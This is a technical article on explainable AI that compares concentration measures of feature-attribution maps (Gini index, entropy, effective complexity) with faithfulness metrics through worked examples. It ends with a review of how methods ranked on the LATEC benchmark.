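| Rising tide: add a constant to every entry | 14, 13, 12, 11 | Fall | 0.05 | 1.38 |
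| Cloning: repeat the whole list | 4, 3, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Stay the same | 0.25 | 1.97 |
| Bill Gates: make one entry enormous | 40, 3, 2, 1 | Rise | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Babies: add entries of zero | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Rise | 0.63 | 1.28 |

Only the Gini index had all six properties, so Hurley and Rickard recommend it. Counting zeros satisfied only scaling and babies. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the entries with the square root of the sum of their squares, failed only cloning, which Hurley and Rickard admit is a debatable requirement for some applications.

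Having all the properties is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with the Robin Hood, scaling and cloning properties must also have the Bill Gates and babies properties. They also chose the properties for signals, where a compact representation is useful in itself. None of the properties concerns whether the numbers describe a model correctly.

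The rising-tide example shows why a concentration score can be useful alongside a faithfulness score. The map (14, 13, 12, 11) has a perfect faithfulness correlation, but it spreads the credit almost evenly, so its Gini index is only 0.05.

### Entropy complexity

Bhatt and colleagues convert the attributions to shares of the total absolute attribution and calculate the Shannon entropy of those shares:

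$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole total and $\ln d$ when all $d$ features have equal shares. For four features the maximum is 1.39, so map A, at 1.28, is nearly as spread out as possible.

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy makes the score easier to read. The result is the number of equally weighted features that would have the same entropy. It is 3.6 for map A, 2.9 for map C and 1 for map B.

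Hurley and Rickard tested a measure called Shannon entropy, and it failed all six tests. That result does not apply to the version by Bhatt and colleagues, because Hurley and Rickard's formula uses squared values and differs in other ways. The version by Bhatt and colleagues passes four of the six tests, as the table of properties shows. It fails cloning because repeating the list adds $\ln 2$ to the entropy, and it fails babies because extra zeros leave the entropy unchanged.

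### Effective complexity

To define effective complexity, the number of top-ranked features needed to keep the output within a tolerance, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez write $M_k$ for the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions. These keep their values while the remaining features vary at random. The score is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde{x})\big) \mid \tilde{x}_{M_k} = x_{M_k}\right] < \varepsilon$$

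Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered input, $\ell$ measures the error in the output and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

The calculation is simpler if the evaluator sets the removed features to 0 and uses the absolute error. With a tolerance of 1.5, the output of the four-feature model must stay above 8.5. Map A ranks the features from $x_1$ down to $x_4$. Keeping the top two features gives an output of 7, which is too low, but keeping the top three gives 9, so the map's effective complexity is 3. Map C ranks the features in the same order, so its effective complexity is also 3.

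Map B ranks $x_1$ first and ties the others. If the tie-break puts $x_4$ last, the top three features give 9 and the score is 3. If it puts $x_2$ or $x_3$ last, the top three give only 7 or 8, and the score is 4. A random tie-break therefore gives a score of 4 with probability 2/3.

Map B scores so differently on effective complexity because calculating it requires running the model, while the other three scores come from the attribution vector alone. Any method can reach an entropy of 0 on any model by keeping one entry and deleting the rest, but effective complexity can't fall below 3 for any map of this model, because no two features keep the output above 8.5. The reversed map (1, 2, 3, 4) has the same non-zero count, Gini index and entropy as map A, but its effective complexity is 4 because $x_1$ comes last.

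Chalasani and colleagues define sparseness as irrelevant or weakly relevant features having negligible attributions. The Gini index tests only part of this definition, because it can show that many attributions are negligible but not which features are irrelevant. Most measures of size have the same limitation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed metrics for explanations and found 51 that measure an explanation's size, including those that use counts, entropy and the Gini index. It classes such measures as independent of the model.

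Effective complexity is close to a faithfulness metric because it is the number of features at which the sufficiency error drops below the tolerance. A low score therefore requires both a good ranking and a model whose output depends on few features. Subhash and colleagues describe it as the minimum complexity needed for an acceptable degree of faithfulness.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested it on a function with a known formula and six inputs, two of which have no effect:

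$$f = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_1+x_2} - x_4\sin x_3 + x_3$$

At the chosen point, $x_4$ was 0.99, so the last two terms almost cancelled and $x_3$ had little effect. Gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients all gave non-zero attributions to the four active inputs. The effective complexity was 3 for gradients and input times gradient, 4 for Integrated Gradients, and 6 for random attributions. Integrated Gradients ranked $x_1$ below $x_3$ and $x_4$.

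The differences were larger for the news excerpt, about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea. All three methods had a non-zero count of 25, but effective complexity was 17 for gradients, 13 for input times gradient and 6 for Integrated Gradients. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez then kept each method's top words and replaced the others with random words from the dataset. The network still chose the same topic for 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered excerpts, so the six words from Integrated Gradients preserved the topic about as well as the 17 from gradients. This is a good demonstration of the measure, though it covers only one excerpt.

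The score has its own weaknesses. It depends on the tolerance. For map A, it is 2 with a tolerance of 3.5 and 4 with a tolerance of 0.5. It also depends on the replacement values, so unfamiliar inputs cause problems for it as they do for removal curves. Finally, it measures how many features an explanation would need to show, which may be far fewer than it does show. A reader of the Integrated Gradients map still sees colour on words that the score does not count.

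### When the measures disagree

The Gini index and entropy complexity both put map B first, map C second and map A last. They do not always agree, even though both use the same shares:

| Shares of the total | Non-zero count | Gini index | Entropy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The map with one dominant feature is more concentrated by the Gini index, but the map with two equal features is more concentrated by entropy. This is mainly because entropy penalises small shares heavily. In the first map, the three shares of 0.07 hold only 21% of the total but contribute 0.56 of the entropy of 0.74. A method can therefore score much better on entropy by setting faint attributions to exactly zero, even though a reader would not notice the change.

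The curve behind the Gini index shows when such a conflict is possible. In map C, the smallest feature, the smallest two and the smallest three all hold less of the total than they do in map A. Map C's curve therefore lies below map A's throughout, so any measure with the Robin Hood and scaling properties must rate map C as more concentrated. In the table above, the curves cross. The smallest two features hold nothing in the first map and 14% in the second, but the smallest three hold 50% in the first and 21% in the second. There is no neutral answer in this case, because the result depends on whether a long tail of weak features matters more than the lack of a single dominant one.

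Effective complexity does not settle which explanation is more concentrated either, because the ranking depends on the tolerance. Suppose each set of shares gives the true contributions in a model without interactions whose output is 1. With a tolerance of 0.25, effective complexity is two for the model with two equal features and one for the model with a dominant feature. With a tolerance of 0.05, it is still two for the first model but rises to four for the second.

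Subhash and colleagues note that entropy may also fail to match people's idea of complexity. A list with two equally important reasons and a list with one important reason and three minor ones both seem simple to most readers. A difference of 0.05 in entropy or 0.04 in the Gini index is a weak basis for choosing between them.

### Negative attributions and rescaling

The Gini index and entropy complexity use absolute values, so they don't depend on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. The map (4, −3, 2, −1) has the same scores as map A, but its entries add up to 2 instead of 10. It would also be harder to read, since a reader has to track evidence in both directions. For a loan applicant, the sign may be the most important part of the explanation.

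Removing the negative values first does not solve the problem. The map becomes (4, 0, 2, 0), its Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.58, and its entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.64. The explanation seems far more concentrated only because it now omits the evidence against the prediction. Grad-CAM discards negative values as part of the method, so comparing its concentration with that of a method that keeps them partly measures the effect of discarding them.

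The guidelines for Quantus list the treatment of signs and the choice of normalisation, or rescaling, among the settings that usually influence results significantly. Dividing every attribution by the largest one does not change the Gini index or the entropy, because neither depends on scale. Min-max scaling, which Dembinsky and colleagues describe as widely used, moves the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, which can change both measures. For example, it turns (4, 0, 0, −4) into (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), so the two irrelevant features now have moderate attributions and the feature that counted most strongly against the prediction has an attribution of 0. The Gini index drops from 0.50 to 0.38, and the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.04.

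### The number of features

Entropy scores are hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of features, because entropy alone does not measure concentration relative to input size. An entropy of 6 corresponds to about 400 equally weighted features, which is half of a 28 × 28 pixel image but less than 1% of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

Because the Gini index is relative, it is sensitive to features that were never likely to matter. Chalasani and colleagues encountered this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most of each image is black, and with a dataset of mushrooms. The mushroom data have 22 descriptive fields, such as colour. Before training, the researchers converted these into 120 columns, one for each possible value of each field, with a 1 if the mushroom has that value and a 0 if it doesn't.

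Suppose that all 22 fields contribute equally to a prediction. The Gini index is 0 over the original fields. It rises to 0.82 over the 120 columns, because Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns zero attribution to the 98 empty columns. The model, the mushroom and the importance of each field are the same. Entropy ignores the extra zeros, so it is 3.09 in both cases.

To study a training method, Chalasani and colleagues therefore measured how the Gini index changed between two models trained on the same data, rather than interpreting the raw values. Dividing entropy by its maximum, $\ln d$, would make it relative too, but like the Gini index, it would then depend on empty columns. In the mushroom example, it would fall from 1 to 0.65.

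Cloning matters when methods work at different resolutions. Enlarging a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid to 224 × 224 pixels turns each cell into 1,024 pixels. If the enlargement copies the values, the Gini index stays the same, but the entropy rises by $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.93. Even a map with a single active cell then has an entropy of 6.93, while a method that works on individual pixels could reach 0. Most software interpolates between cells, which changes both scores somewhat, but the large rise in entropy remains. The Gini index is therefore better for comparing coarse and detailed maps of the same image.

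### Scattered pixels and compact patches

None of the four measures depends on where the features are. Hurley and Rickard consider only measures whose score stays the same when the entries are rearranged. This requirement makes sense for the columns of a table, which have no natural order. In a photograph, it gives a solid patch over a dog's face the same Gini index as the same attribution values scattered over the whole picture.

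Grouping pixels into regions before scoring brings some of this information back. Take a 4 × 4 image divided into four blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, with four pixels that each have an attribution of 1 and all others at 0. In one map the four pixels fill the top-left block, and in the other they are in the corners of the image. The evaluator adds up the attributions in each block:

| Map | Gini index, pixels | Entropy, pixels | Gini index, blocks | Entropy, blocks |
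|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filled block | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Four corners | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The pixel scores are identical, and the block scores are as far apart as they can be. But the block scores depend on where the patch falls on the grid. If the solid patch moves to the centre of the image, it covers one pixel of every block and scores the same as the four corners. Regions that follow the outlines of objects would avoid this, but they would rely on the software that draws the outlines. Adding up attributions also lets positive and negative values cancel, so a region with strong evidence in both directions can look irrelevant.

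Dembinsky and colleagues found only two publications that proposed a metric for measuring position directly, compared with 51 for size. One metric is the area of the smallest box that contains all the attributions above a threshold, which is 4 pixels for the filled block and 16 for the four corners. The other adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so fragmented maps score worse.

These metrics are biased towards compact blobs. A thin outline around a ship may be just as easy to recognise, but it scores worse because it needs a large box and has many sharp edges. A map of a photograph with a dog on each side also needs a large box, even if it marks both dogs precisely. The position of highlighted pixels matters to readers mainly because it helps them recognise objects, and neither metric tests whether it does.

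### Whether concentrated explanations help people

Much of the support for the argument from limited attention comes from general psychology, and evidence about saliency explanations is thin.

Subhash and colleagues write that studies with people often find that the mental effort of reading an explanation affects how useful it is, citing Narayanan and colleagues (2018) and Lage and colleagues (2019). Narayanan and colleagues measured the complexity of sets of if-then rules by counting the lines, the terms in the longest explanation, the repeated terms and the distinct concepts. A person has to read a rule term by term, so every extra term plausibly adds effort. But a viewer can take in thousands of coloured pixels in a heatmap at once if they form a recognisable shape. Findings about rules therefore probably apply better to a list of reasons on a credit notice than to a heatmap of a photograph.

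Subhash and colleagues also cite Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) as showing that penalising complex explanations during training can make the resulting model easier for people to understand. This evidence is relevant, but such training changes the model as well as its explanations, so it does not establish that a more concentrated explanation of the same model would help people understand it.

How an explanation is displayed may matter more than how concentrated the underlying vector is. A notice that lists two reasons takes the same effort to read whether the vector has a Gini index of 0.3 or 0.9, but the amount it leaves out changes. The top two features hold 70% of the total attribution in map A and 83% in map C. If the attributions are accurate, greater concentration makes such a shortened list less misleading.

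Asking people which explanations they prefer would not settle the question. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a prediction more readily when it came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. They also cite studies showing that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. People might well prefer a clean map with one bright spot but learn less from it.

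A better experiment would show participants several explanations of the same prediction that differ in concentration but are equally accurate about the features they include, then test whether participants can predict how the model responds when an input changes. It would need to test lists and heatmaps separately and include expert readers, such as the scientist studying protein interactions. Without such results, there is no basis for saying that a Gini index of 0.8 is better for a reader than 0.6, or that either is concentrated enough.

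## How concentration and faithfulness come into conflict

The three maps of the four-feature model now have scores for both criteria:

| Score | Better if | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Higher | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Entropy complexity | Lower | 1.28 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Effective complexity | Lower | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| Area under the removal curve | Lower | 3.75 | 3.75 to 4.75 | 3.75 |
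| Monotonicity | Higher | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 3.5 | 0.67 |

Map A has the best or tied-best score on every measure of faithfulness, but the worst Gini index and entropy. Map B has the best Gini index and entropy, but the worst correlation and infidelity.

This conflict follows from the formulas. Removing feature $i$ from the model lowers the output by a fixed amount $w_i$, so with single removals

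$$\text{infidelity} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(a_i - w_i)^2$$

The result is 0 only if every attribution $a_i$ equals $w_i$, so only map A has a perfect score, and the model determines map A's Gini index, which is 0.25. The Gini index and entropy do not depend on $w$, and they are best for a map with a single non-zero entry. No map can therefore be best on both faithfulness and concentration unless the model relies on only one feature.

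Other faithfulness metrics are less strict. Correlation is perfect for any map of the form $c\,w_i + k$ with a positive $c$. Subtracting 1 from every entry of map A gives (3, 2, 1, 0), which still has a correlation of 1.00. Its Gini index rises to 0.42, although it wrongly shows $x_4$ as irrelevant. The removal curve is looser still, because any map with the features in the right order gets the best score. Looser metrics therefore allow a map to become more concentrated without lowering its faithfulness score.

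### Leaving features out

The simplest way to concentrate a map is to set its smaller entries to zero. Map B is the extreme case. It leaves out 60% of the output, and correlation and infidelity both register the loss. The intermediate steps show how the cost grows:

| Map | Output left out | Gini index | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
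| 4, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 3.5 |

Omitting a contribution adds a quarter of its square to the infidelity. Leaving out $x_4$ therefore adds 0.25, while leaving out $x_2$ adds 2.25. Dropping small contributions raises infidelity only slightly, so a modest amount of truncation can seem worthwhile.

In some settings the number of reasons is fixed in advance. Shanklin and colleagues compare only credit-denial notices that name the same number of factors, so length cannot affect how the notices rank. The lender still has to choose that number, and the official interpretation of the US rules forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. If the contributions to a denial were 4, 3, 2 and 1, a notice naming only the first factor would be hard to defend, since the second contributed three quarters as much.

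### Exaggerating the differences

Squaring the entries of map A and rescaling them to the same total gave map C, which is more concentrated. Higher powers go further:

| Power | Map | Gini index | Entropy complexity | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (map A) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 (map C) | 5.33, 3, 1.33, 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 7.23, 2.29, 0.45, 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 3.57 |
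| 10 | 9.46, 0.53, 0.01, 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 10.21 |

All four maps have the same removal curve, the same effective complexity and a monotonicity of 1.00, because these scores depend only on the order of the features. The last map has nearly the highest possible Gini index. It attributes 95% of the output to $x_1$, whose true share is 40%, and its infidelity is worse than that of a map that is zero everywhere (7.5).

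Raising positive attributions to a power above 1 concentrates them for any model, unless the non-zero entries are all equal, and requires no new information about the model. A researcher who evaluates image explanations with deletion, insertion and the Gini index could therefore square every map and report better sparseness with no loss of faithfulness. Adding a metric that uses the attribution values rather than only their order, such as infidelity, would reveal the manipulation.

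The Gini index is calculated from the saliency values, so it is meaningful only if their sizes are. If a saliency map is meant only to rank the features, exaggerated values do no harm, but effective complexity is a more suitable measure than the Gini index.

### Redundant features

Truncation and exaggeration both make a map less accurate. Redundancy causes a different problem, because the short explanation and the long one can both be correct.

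Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of 0. The output is 1. It stays at 1 if either feature is removed alone and falls to 0 only if both are removed.

| Features named | Attributions | Gini index | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As with "superb" and "excellent" in the film review, naming one feature gives perfect sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness, while naming both gives the best score on each. Preferring the shorter explanation therefore means choosing sufficiency over comprehensiveness. Effective complexity also puts sufficiency first. It is 1 for both explanations because it tests only whether the features that remain preserve the output.

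The preference reverses when the model's output requires both features, as with "not" and "bad". For $f = x_1 x_2$, an explanation that names only $x_1$ has perfect comprehensiveness but the worst possible sufficiency.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) works out how many features an explanation needs to pass both tests. Suppose that the smallest set that preserves the output has $\tau_1$ features, and the smallest set whose removal returns the output to its baseline level has $\tau_2$. Suppose also that adding features to either set does not spoil its property. Then some set $S$ does both jobs, and its size satisfies

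$$\max(\tau_1, \tau_2) \le |S| < \tau_1 + \tau_2$$

For the maximum, $\tau_1 = 1$ and $\tau_2 = 2$, so the set must contain exactly two features. An explanation that passes both tests can be much longer than one that is only sufficient. If a model takes the maximum of ten features that all equal 1, keeping any one of them preserves the output, but only removing all ten reduces it to 0, so an explanation must include all ten to pass both tests.

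#### Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets

Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets represent two families of explanation methods that treat redundancy in opposite ways. For the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is ½. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that preserves the output on its own but would not if any member were removed. The maximum has two such subsets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$.

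Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates the contrast with a made-up model that scores film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of them. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good", which excludes "nice".

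Suppose that an explanation may name only two words. The two with the highest Shapley values and the two in the minimal sufficient subset score as follows:

| Words named | Output with only these words | Sufficiency | Output without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "nice" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both explanations have the same length, and each wins on one metric. Naming all three words would give the best score on both.

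Camburu argues that neither family is wrong. In her terms, Shapley values describe the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, while a minimal sufficient subset describes what the model used on that input alone. She would let the user choose between them. For her film model, the shorter explanation is arguably more accurate, because the model found "very good" and never checked for "nice".

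That argument does not work for every model. A program that checks $x_1$ first, and checks $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is 0, gives the same outputs as the maximum when the inputs are zeros and ones. When both features are 1, naming $x_1$ alone describes what this program did, but it would be an arbitrary choice for a program that compares the two features. No test that uses only outputs can distinguish the two programs, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot show whether the short explanation describes the computation better.

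*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) treats contribution and redundancy as separate questions. In its example, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus random noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for $X_3$. MinShap uses the minimum of each feature's contribution over all feature orders instead of the average, which gives (0, 0, 1) and raises the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.67.

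The rule is meant to choose features for a whole dataset, and using it to explain a single prediction would be risky. For the maximum of two features, each feature adds nothing once the other is present, so each has a minimum contribution of 0 and gets no credit, which makes the most compact explanation an empty one.

Short explanations can also omit evidence that cancels out. Another of Camburu's models adds up scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. It gives the top score of 1 to a review that mentions an "amazing appearance", a "good smell" and a "bad taste". The smell adds 0.6 and the taste subtracts 0.6, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance". A brewer who read it would not learn that the model had counted the taste against the beer. The Shapley values include the other words, but they give "taste" only 0.03 and "smell" 0.15, although the model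 treats the two aspects alike.

Listing every minimal sufficient subset would avoid an arbitrary choice between equally good ones, but it would make the explanation longer. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) notes that many methods return only one subset. Another method returns several but does not let them share a feature. If a model rates the taste in "Tastes good, refreshing", this method finds "Tastes" with "good" and then misses "Tastes" with "refreshing".

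Camburu describes a study by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, that gives a little evidence about which answer people prefer. In the study, three people earn money according to the highest score any one achieves. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and participants divided the 5 units of money as 3, 2 and 0. These are the Shapley values, which give a share to the person who scored 4 even though that score did not affect the payout. Camburu points out that the paper does not report how many people took part or what instructions they received. People who are asked how to share money may also think about fairness, which is not the issue when a lender explains a refusal.

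### Models that use many features

If a model relies on many features equally, an accurate map has to be spread out. For example, a model might add up 100 features, each contributing 0.1 to an output of 10. The only map with an infidelity of 0 has 100 equal entries. Its Gini index is 0, and its entropy is 4.61, the highest possible value. With a tolerance of 1.5, its effective complexity is 86. These scores reflect how the model works, and a different attribution method could improve the Gini index and entropy only by giving a less accurate map.

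Faithfulness metrics can miss such misreporting. A map that keeps ten of the correct entries and sets the rest to zero has a Gini index of 0.90 but leaves out nine tenths of the output. With single removals, its infidelity is still only 0.009, because each missing entry is small. A map that is zero everywhere scores 0.010, so the low value does not show that the truncated map is faithful. If the evaluator removes 50 features at a time, the infidelity of the truncated map rises to about 20, while that of the correct map stays at 0.

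Neural networks that classify images may be models of this kind. Their gradient maps usually look grainy, and researchers often call the grain noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that much of it reflects the network itself. Most image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Its graph has a sharp corner, and networks that use it can respond abruptly to changes in individual pixels.

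To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends, repeating the training from ten random starting points in each case. They scored each saliency map by its expected frequency, which is higher when the map has more fine detail. On three image datasets, one of them at two sizes, the score rose on average as the bend became sharper. The attribution method was the same throughout, so the networks must have caused the difference.

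This is good evidence that some scatter is real, but it concerns smoothness rather than concentration. A uniformly grey map, for example, is perfectly smooth but has the highest possible entropy. The trade-off that Mehrpanah and colleagues report also depends partly on their definitions. They measure complexity by the expected frequency of a map, and unfaithfulness by how far smoothing changes that frequency. By these definitions, smoothing that makes a map simpler also counts as making it less faithful, whatever detail it removes.

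### When the criteria agree

The conflict disappears when the model relies on few features. Map B explains $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ poorly, but it explains $f = 4x_1$ perfectly, with an infidelity of 0. Its Gini index is 0.75, the highest possible, for both models, so the index can't show whether the map is concise or misleading.

A model may also use many features overall but few for any one prediction. A decision tree with thousands of branches might test only ten features to make one prediction. Subhash and colleagues give this as the reason for explaining predictions one at a time, as LIME does, since an explanation that is far too incomplete for the whole model can be accurate for one input. They also point out that the tension does not arise if the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, like a linear regression with few terms.

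Faithfulness and concentration can both improve when a cleaner map replaces a noisy one. Suppose the true contributions are (4, 3, 0, 0) and a method returns (3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5). Correcting the errors lowers the infidelity from 0.25 to 0 and raises the Gini index from 0.39 to 0.54.

Removing noise can make a saliency map less concentrated. If the true contributions are all 2.5 and a noisy method returns (4, 3, 2, 1), the noisy map has a Gini index of 0.25, while the correct map has a Gini index of 0. Improving accuracy moves a map towards the model's own level of concentration, which may be higher or lower than the noisy map's.

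This may explain why research on smoothing has produced conflicting results. According to Subhash and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging explanations over nearby inputs makes them more faithful under certain assumptions, while Bansal and colleagues found that it made gradient maps less faithful. Averaging helps if the fine detail it removes is error and harms if the model responds to that detail, but readers can't tell which happened from the smoother picture.

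Grouping features can shorten an explanation without making it less accurate. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe an applicant's credit history, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ describe debts, map A becomes 7 for history and 3 for debts. The two numbers still add up to 10, and each correctly predicts the effect of removing its group. The reader loses only the detail within each group. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which limits the number of terms in a linear explanation, identifies a related mismatch. Its limit counts yes-or-no columns, such as one for each possible occupation, while people usually think of occupation as a single attribute. Counting attributes instead would bring the limit closer to what a reader has to take in.

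A short, faithful explanation can be hard to find even when one exists. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* states that finding the best explanation of the kind it studies is NP^PP-hard for a neural network, so no efficient exact method is known. A long explanation might therefore mean that the model uses many features, or only that the method failed to find a shorter one.

### How much accuracy to give up for simplicity

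Boggust and colleagues regard saliency maps as abstractions and compare them to test accuracy, the share of test examples a model gets right. Test accuracy leaves out nearly everything about how a model performs, but people find it useful and combine it with other summaries. They think users should decide what information their task can do without.

Camburu gives more weight to the danger of unfaithful explanations, which can persuade people to trust a hazardous model or reject a reliable one. On this view, a simple but wrong explanation can be worse than none, because someone with no explanation at least knows that the reason is unknown.

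The comparison with test accuracy justifies omissions but not errors, because test accuracy is a true statement about one aspect of a model. Map C is therefore hard to defend. It misstates three of the four contributions, and it gives the reader just as many entries to read as map A.

Map B is harder to judge. It correctly shows that $x_1$ contributed 4, but whether its zeros are false depends on how people read them, because a heatmap leaves a feature blank both when it was not used and when it is just not shown. A list can avoid this problem by adding a line for the remainder: $x_1$ contributed 4, and all other features together contributed 6. This is almost as short as map B, and it shows that the explanation covers less than half of the output.

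*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error, but this does not settle the matter in favour of Boggust and colleagues. In the proof, "simpler" means that a shorter computer program could produce the explanation, and "error" means any difference between its outputs and the model's. An explanation without error in this sense is a complete copy of the model's behaviour, so it takes as long a program as the model does. A saliency map is a much smaller claim about one prediction, and the proof does not rule out a short list that is correct about that prediction.

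Subhash and colleagues describe two ways to avoid settling on a single level of simplicity. Gilpin and colleagues proposed judging explanations along the whole curve from the most faithful to the simplest. The table of truncated maps is a small example of such a curve, in which dropping $x_4$ reduces faithfulness far less than dropping $x_2$. Buçinca and colleagues instead tried to change readers' behaviour, using interfaces that encourage people to stay engaged with more complex information.

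Neither approach deals with features that matter for reasons other than their size. Suppose that $x_4$ is the applicant's sex. It contributes only 1 of the 10 units, so truncation removes it first, and the infidelity rises by just 0.25. Shanklin and colleagues note that credit-denial notices cannot discourage discrimination if a lender can give an innocuous reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic. For an auditor looking for discrimination, the smallest entry in the map may be the most important, but a score that weighs omissions by their size will penalize its loss only slightly.

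## What benchmarks found when the criteria were scored together

In theory, a more concentrated explanation can be more or less faithful, depending on the model and on what the method leaves out. Several research groups have applied common attribution methods and scored the same explanations for both concentration and faithfulness. The largest of these benchmarks, LATEC by Klein and colleagues, covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics.

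### How LATEC ranks the methods

LATEC uses three kinds of data:

- **Images** are photographs, retina scans and aerial pictures.
- **Volumes** are three-dimensional medical scans.
- **Point clouds** are shapes recorded as a set of points in space, such as a face or a chair.

The benchmark uses three datasets of each kind and three neural networks for each dataset. Two of the networks are convolutional. The third is a transformer, which computes "attention" weights that control how much each part of the input draws on the others. Three of the 17 methods turn these weights into a map, so they work only on transformers. Grad-CAM and two related methods are missing for point clouds. This leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset. Klein and colleagues scored each with 20 metrics, which gives the 7,560 combinations they report, and used 50 inputs for each combination.

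Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure concentration. The concentration metrics are the Gini index, entropy complexity and the version of "effective complexity" that counts attributions above a threshold. All three can be computed from the attribution vector alone, without running the model.

Klein and colleagues standardise the scores before combining them. The metrics have different units and some have no upper limit, so one metric would dominate an average of the raw scores. They take the median of the standardised scores over the 50 inputs, average these medians over the networks and datasets for one kind of data, and then rank the methods separately on each metric. They summarise each method by the mean, median and standard deviation of its ranks.

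Ranking makes criteria with different units comparable but hides how much the methods differ. For example, the six methods with almost identical infidelity on the Diamonds dataset would still rank from first to sixth.

### Results for images

The table gives average ranks for nine of the methods on images, calculated from the published rank on each metric. A rank of 1 is best and 17 is worst, so a method ranked at random would average 9.

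| Method | Faithfulness (11 metrics) | Concentration (3 metrics) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Input times gradient | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 17.0 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation on the input with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back through the network. Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines.

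The results for LRP and Expected Gradients look like a clear trade-off between faithfulness and concentration. LRP came first on all three concentration metrics, but only KernelSHAP and LIME had worse average faithfulness. Expected Gradients was among the best for faithfulness but came last on all three concentration metrics.

The other methods do not fit this pattern. DeepLIFT ranked second for concentration and better than average for faithfulness, while KernelSHAP did badly on both. Across all the methods, the correlation between the two average ranks is close to zero, so a method's concentration is almost no help in predicting its faithfulness, and the two do not trade off at a fixed rate.

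KernelSHAP is the weakest of these examples, because Klein and colleagues fitted it to only ten altered copies of each image. They had divided the image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and ten outputs cannot determine 196 attributions. They also used only ten copies for LIME. Both methods would probably have ranked higher for faithfulness with a few thousand copies, though the computation would have taken much longer.

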